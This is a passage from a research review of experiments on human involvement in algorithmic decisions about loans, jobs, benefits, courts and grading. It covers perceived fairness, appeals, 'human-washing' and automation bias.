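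The job seekers' appeal was always a re-review by a human, so their choices can't show how much they valued a second review and how much they valued having a human do it. The 2022 experiment by Lyons and colleagues varied the two separately, and its results suggest that the kind of review people get matters at least as much as who conducts it.

### A human before the decision or an appeal after it

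Our loan applicant could ask for a human review at the bank that refused him automatically, but perhaps not at the bank where an employee checked his file first. The job seekers' choices suggest the second bank would be more attractive on average, since they valued human involvement at 0.272 and an appeal at 0.156.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues asked 295 people to imagine applying for a loan and to choose between a bank where a human oversees the decision before it reaches the applicant and a bank where a human reviews it if the applicant appeals. People preferred the bank with human oversight before the decision reached them, a preference the researchers attributed to aversion to algorithms.

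Xia and colleagues think this preference is a mistake, or at least that people haven't considered the alternative properly. An appeal gives a refused applicant a second chance, while built-in review can help or hurt an applicant, because the employee might reverse a decision that would have favoured them.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's program approves 60 of 100 loan applicants and refuses 40. An employee reviewing its decisions would reverse one in ten approvals and one in ten refusals. If she reviews every case, she grants loans to 4 refused applicants and takes them away from 6 approved ones. If she reviews only appeals from refused applicants, she grants up to 4 loans and takes none away. An applicant who is prepared to appeal and cares only about getting the loan should choose the second arrangement.

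In a second study, the researchers told some of the 974 participants that a human's revision could help them but could also lead to an unfavourable outcome, especially if the first decision had been in their favour. They also varied whether an algorithm or a human made that first decision. The explanation shifted people's preferences towards review on appeal, and the size of the shift depended on who had made the first decision. This interaction was very unlikely to be due to chance but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

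If people gave their first answer mainly because they thought a human would improve their chances, more of them should have noticed that a human can also make things worse. Perhaps they imagined only the case in which the program had refused them, which is when people most want a human. They may also have found it insulting for a machine to refuse them, even temporarily.

However, the explanation was a bit one-sided, because it included a drawback of built-in review but none of the drawbacks of appealing, such as having to learn the procedure, find the documents and wait. Someone who knows she tends to leave official letters unopened could sensibly prefer a bank that checks her case without being asked. Xia and colleagues also point out that review on appeal is cheaper for firms, but this is largely because many people won't appeal and so won't be helped by it.

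### When people choose the algorithm

Bambauer and Risch, two American law professors, think scholars exaggerate how much people dislike algorithms. They surveyed more than 4,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 3,971 usable answers. Each person imagined a decision about a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a contested traffic fine. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, gave some facts about both, and let the person switch.

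Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary by the same two authors, reports that 52.2% chose the algorithm overall. The survey gave the algorithm an advantage, which may help explain the apparent conflict with the job seekers' strong preference for a human. The algorithm was cheaper or faster than the human in some versions and equal in others, but never more expensive or slower. The 52.2% is an average over all versions, so it would have been lower if fewer of them had made the algorithm cheaper or faster.

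| What people learned | Share who chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm offers a better price or benefit | 61% |
| Algorithm and human offer the same price or benefit | 43% |
| Algorithm is faster | 57% |
| Algorithm and human are equally fast | 48% |
| Equal on both price and speed | 38% |

When neither the price nor the speed favoured the algorithm, 62% of people chose the human. When they also knew nothing about the error rates, 65% did. So this survey, like the others, found that people prefer a human if all else is equal. It adds evidence that many of them change their minds easily. The price advantage could be large, though. The gift card might be $15 with the algorithm and $5 with the human, or the fine $200 instead of $300, and people would receive the benefit only if the decision went their way.

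People also preferred accuracy, with 74% choosing a decision-maker with a low error rate over one with a high error rate. This fits the job seekers' choices, where a large enough fall in the error rate made up for the absence of a human. But a better deal made people more willing to accept errors. The share who chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human of unknown accuracy rose from 26% when the price was the same to 42% when the algorithm offered a better deal.

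Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. For the traffic fine, 56% chose the human, and for the gift card, 56.4% chose the algorithm. The bank loan doesn't fit this pattern very well, because 58.4% chose the algorithm even though a loan surely matters more than a coffee shop gift card and probably more than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

The wish for influence might explain the traffic fine better. In that story, a driver slows down at a stop sign without quite stopping, as most drivers do, and decides to contest the ticket. He probably broke the rule, but a judge who has done the same thing might let him off, while a program with a fixed set of variables seems less likely to. The traffic case is also the only one of the four in which someone challenges an earlier decision, so it most resembles review on request. This is an interpretation after the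 fact, and the four stories differ in too many ways to test it.

If this is right, people want a human when their case depends on an excuse, an exception or some sympathy, and are happy to let a program handle a routine application that they expect to pass. That would also explain why so many people ask for a human in interviews where they imagine being wrongly accused or refused.

In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human's when both were equally accurate and participants had to delegate the decision completely. But these participants were using the recommendations to make a decision and were not being judged themselves, so they had no case to plead and no use for a recommender they could persuade. Preferences about whose advice to take are therefore weak evidence of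 whether people want a human or an algorithm to hear their appeal.

### Choices that cost nothing

All of these people chose between hypothetical processes, and their choices had no consequences for them. The job seekers could choose an appeal by ticking the system that offered one, without having to wait for it, gather evidence or worry about annoying an employer they still hoped to work for. The speed of a review mattered to people in the 2022 experiment, so a slow appeal would probably be worth less than 0.156.

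The screen also described an appeal only as "available", so people could imagine an attentive reviewer with plenty of time, which most would want. The experiment did not measure how much they would value ten minutes with a tired official who upholds 95% of rejections.

Answers to conjoint experiments can resemble real behaviour. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared such answers with Swiss towns' votes on whether to grant citizenship to particular immigrants, and found that paired choices came close to the actual results. But the voters had much the same task as the survey respondents, who also read short descriptions and picked someone. The finding may not extend to people seeking a review, who have to do more than choose between descriptions.

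People also seldom get to choose, because the bank or benefits agency decides how it will handle a case. Even in the survey by Bambauer and Risch, where switching took one click, 62% of people assigned to the algorithm stayed with it, and 58% of those assigned to the human stayed with the human. If people must ask for a review, many might not do so simply because it isn't the default.

Disapproval doesn't necessarily stop people from applying either. On five-point scales, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% doubted employers' right to decide this way but intended to apply anyway. Someone who needs a job may have no better option, so an employer can't assume from a steady flow of applications that applicants accept its process.

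The experiments also leave out a rejected person's choice between appealing and giving up. The 0.156 measures how much the option to appeal adds to people's preference for a hiring system before anyone has been turned down. An employer can't use it to predict how many rejected applicants will ask for a re-review. Few may do so if writing the letter takes an evening and another application takes ten minutes.

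## Experiments on whether human involvement makes a decision seem fair

The job seekers in the choice experiment could compare hiring systems before applying, but a refused claimant usually encounters one process and can only judge that one. Fairness experiments are closer to the claimant's position because researchers typically describe a single process to each person and ask how fair it seems.

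### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Most of these studies are vignette experiments. Participants read a short description of a decision and rate how fair it seems, and the researchers randomly vary one or more details of the description. For example, half the participants might read that a program refused a loan, and the other half that a bank employee also checked the program's refusal. If the second group's ratings are higher by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the employee's check.

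In a between-subjects design, each person reads one version, while in a within-subjects design, each person reads several. Comparing versions makes people notice details they might otherwise ignore, as Binns and his co-authors found with styles of explanation. Between-subjects results are usually a better guide to how claimants react, since an agency doesn't show claimants the process they could have had instead.

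Some researchers have people rate overall fairness in a single question with a seven-point scale. Others ask several questions, because a process can be fair in one way and unfair in another. Psychologists commonly distinguish the fairness of the result, the process, the personal treatment and the information people receive. To measure the fairness of the process, many researchers use seven questions by Colquitt, an organisational psychologist. These cover whether people could express their views, whether they influenced the result, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate, open to correction and ethical.

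Only one of the seven questions is about influence over the outcome, and researchers often report just the average. On a scale from −3 to 3, a process that scored 2 on six questions and −3 on influence would still average about 1.3. A process can therefore score well on procedural fairness even if people think nothing they said could have mattered.

### Two experiments in which a supervisor made no difference

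Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people who could imagine being affected by the decision. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each worker read about the algorithm's error rates for different groups and how people had developed and used it. The researchers also told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them, but they had chosen the result at random, which they explained afterwards.

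Wang and her co-authors expected more human involvement to make the process seem fairer. In one version, a human supervised every decision the algorithm made. The workers' ratings gave no evidence that more human involvement helped, according to *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). Workers who passed thought the process much fairer than those who failed, and passing or failing affected their ratings more than whether the algorithm was biased against particular groups.

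Fairness ratings are hard to use for judging a review process because an agency could raise them by granting more claims, whether or not it listened to anyone. Many later researchers have avoided this problem by asking participants to rate the fairness of a decision in a story about somebody else, but those participants have nothing to lose.

Yurrita and colleagues took this approach in their own experiment. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose loan application a bank had refused. The researchers varied four details, which gave 24 versions of the story:

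| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each factor and what would have changed the result |
| Human oversight | None, or an employee who checks the decision if the program's confidence is low |
| Appeal | None, new information sent to the original decision-maker, or a fresh decision by a different human using the old information |
| Purpose of the loan | A house or a holiday |

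Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, and appeals improved ratings of the process. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating. They had planned the study to detect a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between two groups, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

Answers to the individual questions suggest a reason for the null result. Oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased, presumably because an employee can treat two applicants differently. If it also made the process seem more accurate or easier to correct, these effects could have cancelled out in the average. Participants' written answers show a similar conflict, since they wanted the bank both to consider personal circumstances and to follow a standard process based on facts.

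The answers about voice and influence are even more relevant to decision subjects. Participants could rate both negatively even when Kim had a right to appeal, so appeals made the process seem fairer on average without necessarily convincing people that Kim could affect the result. This makes sense because Kim could either send new information to the original decision-maker or have a different human look at the old information, but could not do both. Kim would have needed both if the bank had confused Kim with a namesake, as happened to our loan applicant.

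In 2020, Vaccaro and her co-authors reported less encouraging results from testing several appeal designs with Facebook users. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of the designs improved perceived fairness. Facebook users may already have had low expectations of the company, whereas nobody had any experience with Kim's imaginary bank. An organisation with a record of ignoring appeals probably gains less by announcing a new appeals process.

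### When a human makes the final decision

Nagtegaal (2021) asked public employees about decisions that affected them at work. According to *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), the employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms were fairer for simpler ones. Their fairness ratings for a combination of the two fell in between but were not statistically different from those for a human alone.

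In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report that combining human and algorithmic decision-making improved ratings of procedural fairness for simple tasks. For complex tasks, employees preferred the combination only when they saw it alongside a purely human decision, not when each person saw just one option.

It's hard to say which of these results applies to a review. Adding up a claimant's wages is simple, but it becomes more complex when she explains that some of the money was for petrol. She might reasonably want a program to add up the wages and a person to consider her explanation.

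Yurrita and colleagues found a much clearer benefit in 2025. They began with the landlords described earlier, who had also discussed who should decide cases of illegal holiday rentals. Eight of the 21 thought civil servants could correct the system's errors. Six said an AI system couldn't consider context or let people argue. One wanted to "give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue".

The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people recruited online. Some read that an AI system would assess reported properties and that the city would send a warning letter based on its output. Others read that a civil servant would evaluate the system's output and use their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the system followed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

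Participants rated the decision-maker's ability (whether it was competent), benevolence (whether it meant well by the people affected) and integrity (whether it followed acceptable principles). Adding the civil servant improved all three ratings, accounting for 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in benevolence. It also raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, a large effect for adding a few sentences of text.

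Participants gave both versions negative average ratings for benevolence, −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. The landlords had wanted a human who would hear them out, so the low ratings may be because the civil servant in the story only looked at a screen and sent a letter, without first contacting the owner.

Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis to work out why the civil servant made the process seem fairer. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Perceived ability accounted for 1.40 points of the effect and perceived integrity for 1.23, so either could explain roughly all of the 1.25-point gain. The two estimates can't be separate contributions, because they add up to 2.63 points, which is more than the total gain. People who thought the decision-maker was capable probably also thought it had integrity,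 and the analysis can't easily separate the two beliefs.

It also can't show that these beliefs caused the fairness ratings. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who liked the process might have rated it highly on everything. Participants who agreed with the rules on short-term rentals also rated integrity and fairness somewhat higher, although the rules say nothing about who should make the decision.

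The results appear to favour an instrumental explanation. Ability and integrity predicted perceived fairness, but benevolence didn't once the other two were taken into account. People may have valued the civil servant more as a competent check on the system than as a sympathetic listener. However, they were judging a story in which nobody listened, so the experiment was a weak test of the relational explanation.

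### How much the human has to do

Most researchers compare a program with one fixed type of human involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach instead varied how much the human did. Their participants read about where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, or where to settle refugees. Each person judged one of four procedures without learning how any case had ended:

| Procedure | What participants read |
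|---|---|
| Human | An official analyses the case and decides |
| High involvement | A program makes a prediction, and an official always does their own analysis before deciding |
| Low involvement | The official can decide, but usually relies on the program alone and only sometimes does their own analysis |
| Machine | The program decides, and no human can override it |

People thought high human involvement was the fairest procedure and the machine alone was the least fair. They preferred high involvement even to a purely human decision, which suggests that people don't object to algorithms as such and would rather an official have the program's prediction than not. Perceived differences in the procedures' accuracy explained part of this pattern, as the instrumental account predicts.

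But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also concluded that people didn't seem to care much whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. An official who usually adopts the program's answer may seem about as fair to the public as one who studies every file, even though that official would have trouble passing the European or British test of meaningful involvement.

Other experiments concern legitimacy, which is related to fairness but means roughly whether people think a decision is proper and acceptable. Someone can accept a court's right to rule against her and still think the ruling was unfair. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys about companies' use of algorithms, which varied the data, the result, the safeguards and the importance of the decision. Notices and impact statements generally didn't make decisions seem more legitimate.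 An appeal process could make a decision seem more legitimate when the result was bad, an effect Martin and Waldman call a "legitimacy dividend".

The dividend mostly disappeared when the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race, so a company can't make every algorithm acceptable by adding an appeal. But people can object to such a factor only if they know about it. Participants read which factors the algorithm used, while a real applicant may get a letter that says only "insufficient score".

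In a study of public policy decisions, Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that having a human in the loop made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. This effect was greatest for decisions with serious consequences, such as parole, policing and healthcare. A human who reassures people without being effective could also do the most damage in these decisions.

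They also found that mistakes reduced the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND survey, in which people were more forgiving of humans than of algorithms that wrongly refused a job or a benefit. The surveys asked about different decisions and measured different things, so people may forgive human mistakes more easily only in some settings.

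### Chen and colleagues' experiments on courts

The most direct evidence on the depth of review comes from experiments about judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people think algorithmic judges are less fair than human ones. The news site Innovation Origins reports average fairness scores of 4.4 out of 7 for human judges and slightly below 4 for AI judges. It adds that an AI judge that offered a hearing and gave understandable decisions seemed as fair as a human judge who did neither.

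Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested whether adding a human would close the gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. These require different kinds of judgment. Sentencing depends partly on what someone deserves, bail depends on predictions about what a defendant will do if released, and arbitration settles a dispute between two parties outside court.

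The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The judge's review was either thorough or brief, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), an abstract for a seminar by one of the team. The researchers varied this both for judges working alone and for those using an algorithm, so they could separate the effect of a hasty judge from that of the algorithm.

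People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation.

Participants could read that the review was brief and still think the procedure was as fair as a fully human one, so the effect didn't depend on deceiving them. Similarly, the job seekers had given almost full credit to a human who would never see the applications the AI had rejected.

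A small sample is less likely to explain this finding than it is to explain the null result in the loan experiment. An even split among the five procedures would have put about 1,500 people in each group. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points in the ratings, groups of that size would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 points.

Participants may have had sensible reasons for their ratings. A judge who keeps the final say is responsible for the decision, and people may care about having someone to hold to account as well as about how long that person spent on the file. Participants may also have assumed that an experienced judge can spot a serious mistake quickly. The design was between-subjects, so those who read about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. People who saw both would probably rate the thorough review higher.

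The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. One possible explanation is that a judge who consults an algorithm may pass on its racial bias. Wang and her co-authors cite an analysis by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, which found that an algorithm for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate it did White defendants. People who know about such cases have good reason to want a judge to review the algorithm's output closely.

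Human involvement doesn't always reassure people. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. How much people value a human reviewer seems to depend on how they expect that reviewer to treat them.

The result for Black liberals is less certain than the main finding because the team's description of racial differences changed during the research. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an abstract based on more than 4,800 observations, reported a smaller fairness gap between human and robot courts among Black participants than among White ones. In the Hong Kong abstract, based on more than 7,400 observations, the team emphasised that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as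 less fair than White participants did. The published version limits the exception to Black liberals. These statements could all be true, but a result for one political group within one racial group needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Why the earlier experiments may have found nothing

The experiments differ in what the human did, which may explain some of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Decision | Human's role | Result |
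|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Work qualification | Supervised every algorithmic decision | No gain found |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2023 | Loan | Checked decisions when the program's confidence was low | No gain found |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022 | Policing, school places, refugee settlement | Did their own analysis always or only sometimes | Machine alone rated lowest |
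| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Warning about illegal letting | Evaluated the output and made the decision | Large gain |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Sentencing, bail, arbitration | Consulted a recommendation and made the decision | As fair as a human alone |

Yurrita and colleagues distinguish supervisory control, in which a human monitors the system's decisions, from advisory control, in which the system suggests and the human decides. Both experiments that found no gain in perceived fairness used supervisory control. In the loan experiment, the program referred only cases in which it had low confidence, so the employee might never have seen Kim's application. Participants therefore had little reason to think that the bank's decision involved human judgment.

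This explanation fits the experiments on letting and courts, but it is less clear whether it fits the low-involvement procedure. The official in that procedure usually relied on the program alone, which is close to supervision, yet participants still rated the fully automated procedure lowest. They had read that the official had discretion over the decision, so perhaps people respond to who holds the authority, even if that person seldom uses it.

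The experiments also described the machine differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told people that no human could override it, which makes full automation sound particularly bad. In the loan experiment, a third of participants read that Kim could ask a different human for a new decision. For them, having an employee check the first decision added less to perceived fairness, because Kim could reach a human anyway.

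People may also expect human involvement more in some settings than in others. Many are used to banks that score loan applications by computer, so adding an employee gives them something they may not have missed. Few have seen a court without a judge, so removing the judge takes away something they take for granted. People also can't choose another public body the way they can choose another bank. A landlord, for example, can't pick a different city council to enforce the rules, so she may care more about who is in charge.

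The choice of questions could matter too. The loan experiment averaged the answers to seven questions, including some on consistency and bias that may have lowered the human's score. Participants in the letting experiment answered one question about overall fairness, after 17 others about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity. Thinking about those qualities may have drawn their attention to the civil servant.

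Sample size is a weaker explanation, because the letting experiment had fewer participants than the loan experiment and still found a large effect. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to vary the human's role while keeping the decision, the machine and the questions the same.

### Approval, influence and human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn of human-washing, in which an organisation makes an automated process look legitimate by adding human oversight that does little. Even an organisation that adds a reviewer in good faith might do this, if it sees its satisfaction scores rise and concludes that the reviewer is protecting people.

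In an invented example, a benefits agency refuses 1,000 claims a day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take about 44 officers working seven and a half hours a day, while reviewing each for ten seconds would take one officer under three hours. If claimants rated both arrangements equally fair, an agency that judged its reviews by those ratings would have no reason to pay for the other 43 officers. But an officer with ten seconds can't compare the wage entries or phone the woman whose petrol money the program counted as income.

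Approval could still be useful evidence of influence if people approved more often of reviews in which they had some. Suppose we think an agency is equally likely to run thorough reviews, in which claimants' evidence can change the result, or token reviews, in which it can't. We then learn that most claimants think its reviews are fair. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a thorough review after the survey = odds before the survey × P(approval | thorough) ÷ P(approval | token)

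If approval is equally likely under thorough and token review, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, so the survey provides no evidence about influence. If approval is 80% likely under thorough review and 60% likely under token review, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:3, and the probability of thorough review rises from 50% to about 57%. So even if ratings respond somewhat to the depth of review, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest they can, a favourable survey is weak evidence of influence.

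A judge could review the algorithm's recommendation thoroughly and still give the defendant no influence, for example by never reading the defendant's letter. Chen and colleagues varied how carefully the judge worked, not whether the judge took account of anything the defendant said. Someone studying influence would have to describe what the person submitted and whether the result depended on it.

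Surveys could ask people who have been through a review more directly about their influence, including whether the reviewer responded to the evidence they sent. An agency could publish its score for influence separately from the survey average. Winners would still tend to credit their arguments, and losers would tend to think nobody had listened. The agency could reduce this problem by comparing people who got the same result.

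Participants in most of these experiments were also judging somebody else's case. A claimant who loses her income and then learns that her review took ten seconds may consider it less fair than someone who reads about a brief review online would. But she often won't know how long the review took, and the agency has little reason to tell her.

Human-washing could also make a bad process harder to correct. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that people are more willing to comply with authorities whose procedures they think are fair. This is usually good, but it could also lead fewer people to challenge a wrong refusal because they believe an officer has already considered their case properly. The agency would then receive fewer complaints and could mistake the drop for a sign that its decisions were correct.

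## Experiments on whether reviewers correct wrong outputs

Experiments can test whether reviewers catch mistakes, which fairness ratings can't show, by giving them a wrong output and recording how far they change it. The results vary a good deal. Reviewers tend to do better when they have information the program lacks, but even those who can see the right answer often correct only part of the error.

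### Automation bias and a measure of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows that it is wrong. An officer makes an error of commission if she follows a program's refusal even though the payslips in front of her show that it counted some wages twice. She makes an error of omission if she never looks for a problem because the program didn't flag one.

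People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they disregard an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on automated advice, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces this automation bias. An officer with a long queue of complicated claims and nobody checking her work is therefore in a bad position to notice mistakes in that advice.

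Psychologists often measure reliance by how far someone moves from their own first estimate towards the machine's:

reliance = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (machine's output − first estimate)

If a claimant earned $1,800 last month but a program counted $600 of it twice, the program gives a total of $2,400. An officer who adds up the payslips before seeing that total gets $1,800. If she then settles on $2,100, she has moved $300 of the $600 from her estimate to the program's, so her reliance is 0.5. It would be 0 if she kept her own estimate and 1 if she adopted the program's. If the income limit is $2,000, she would still wrongly refuse the claim at $2,100.

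Whether reliance of 0.5 is good or bad depends on whether the program is right. If the program had been right, the officer would have moved too little toward its figure. An average of 0.5 could also mean that half the officers adopted the program's figure and the other half ignored it.

A sensible level of reliance across all claims can also be harmful in a particular one. If the officer's errors and the program's are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate way to combine their estimates is to give the program a weight of

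σₒ² ÷ (σₒ² + σₚ²)

where σₒ and σₚ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the officer's and the program's errors. If those are $200 and $100, the best weight is 40,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.8. But an officer who applies this weight to the claimant with the double-counted wages arrives at $2,280 and reproduces 80% of the mistake. She needs to recognise that this is a case in which she should stop following the program.

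People are often right to rely on an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person when they estimated something in a picture or forecast a song's popularity. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result, so a professional's confidence in her own judgment does not necessarily help a claimant.

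The order in which reviewers see the case and the system's output may also matter. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system, whose advice they saw either before or after making their own judgments. Wrong advice affected the judgments, particularly when participants saw it first. In built-in review, an agency could have officers assess a file before they see the program's output. This is harder to arrange in review on request, because a reviewer who opens an appeal already knows that the claim was refused.

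### Teachers who checked a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested automation bias among professionals by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 for an exercise in their subject. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

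| Original mark | Supposed source | Average distance from the fair mark after review | Share of the 3-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had given the mark than if they thought a colleague had. The difference was 0.20 points, or 0.30 after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The adjusted difference is 22% of the error that remained when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague. They found no clear difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes sizeable differences in either direction.

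People contest harsh errors. A pupil who gets a 5 has reason to complain if the work deserved an 8, but will probably keep quiet if it deserved a 2. Reviews held on request would therefore mostly involve harsh errors, which are the ones the AI label made teachers more reluctant to correct.

However, the teachers removed more of the error from harsh marks than from lenient ones under either label. They may have been more willing to raise a mark than to lower it, which would help people who ask for a review. They still left a worrying amount of the error in both cases, even though they only had to count the correct answers. Some may have thought that the answers didn't deserve equal credit. They also had little reason to be careful, because the marks didn't affect a real pupil and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. On the other hand, real reviewers seldom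 get a list that shows exactly what is right and wrong.

Goulas and colleagues didn't record what mark each teacher would have given without seeing the 5, so we can't calculate reliance directly. If we assume that all the teachers would have given the harshly marked exercise an 8, and that none went above 8 after seeing the 5, their average reliance was 0.46 on a colleague and 0.53 on an AI, both high for a mark that was plainly wrong.

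It's less clear why the AI label mattered. Megalokonomou explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". Teachers who thought the grader was more able did leave more of the error in place. But they rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so some may have rated it highly to justify leaving its mark alone. Goulas and colleagues also found that teachers thought the AI was less able than a colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the AI because they thought it was better.

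The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Some of the groups' estimates overlap, so these differences aren't a sound basis for a school to choose its reviewers.

In their closing comments, several teachers wrote that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's family circumstances. The exercise included no such information and gave the teachers no contact with pupils, who could have told them, for example, that they had missed lessons because of illness.

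### When changes make the output worse

Reviewers can also fail by changing too much. Sele and Chugunova found that most participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations, and also tested whether letting people adjust the recommendations made the predictions more accurate. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked on a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and a recommended prediction. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

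Predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants couldn't change them and by 18.0 when they could. The increase in error is small, but human review is supposed to reduce error.

These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they were slightly less likely to change a recommendation that was badly wrong, changing 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. Their changes to the badly wrong ones were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. An agency therefore can't show that its reviewers are doing a good job just by showing that they often disagree with the program.

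But participants had almost no way of recognising the large errors, because the algorithm had used the same nine facts they saw. If a student with an average profile came top in the test, a person and an algorithm would both have predicted an average result. Participants also never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been, so they couldn't improve with practice.

The experiment therefore tested whether people can predict better than a statistical model when both use the same data, which people usually can't. It has the same limitation as Huq's evidence about probation officers. An officer who receives a claimant's petrol receipts has information the program never used, so we can't assume her changes would make the result worse.

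### Who gets their errors corrected

Reviewers may correct mistakes about some people more readily than mistakes about others. If they correct 60% of wrongful refusals overall, the rate could be 60% for everyone, or 70% for the two thirds of claimants from the majority population and 40% for the third from a minority.

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this kind of selective adherence. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias. When the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source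 of the prediction again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find the selective pattern. A scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had recently shaken the Dutch government, and they suggest it had made officials more alert to the problem. That's plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes from ordinary citizens, not officials.

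The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed arithmetic tasks or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they had chosen did.

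Some professionals decided alone. Others got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and did so in about 55% of cases. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the recommendation about half the time, so they weren't deferring blindly. But their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and some overrode the fair AI's recommendations to suit such preferences.

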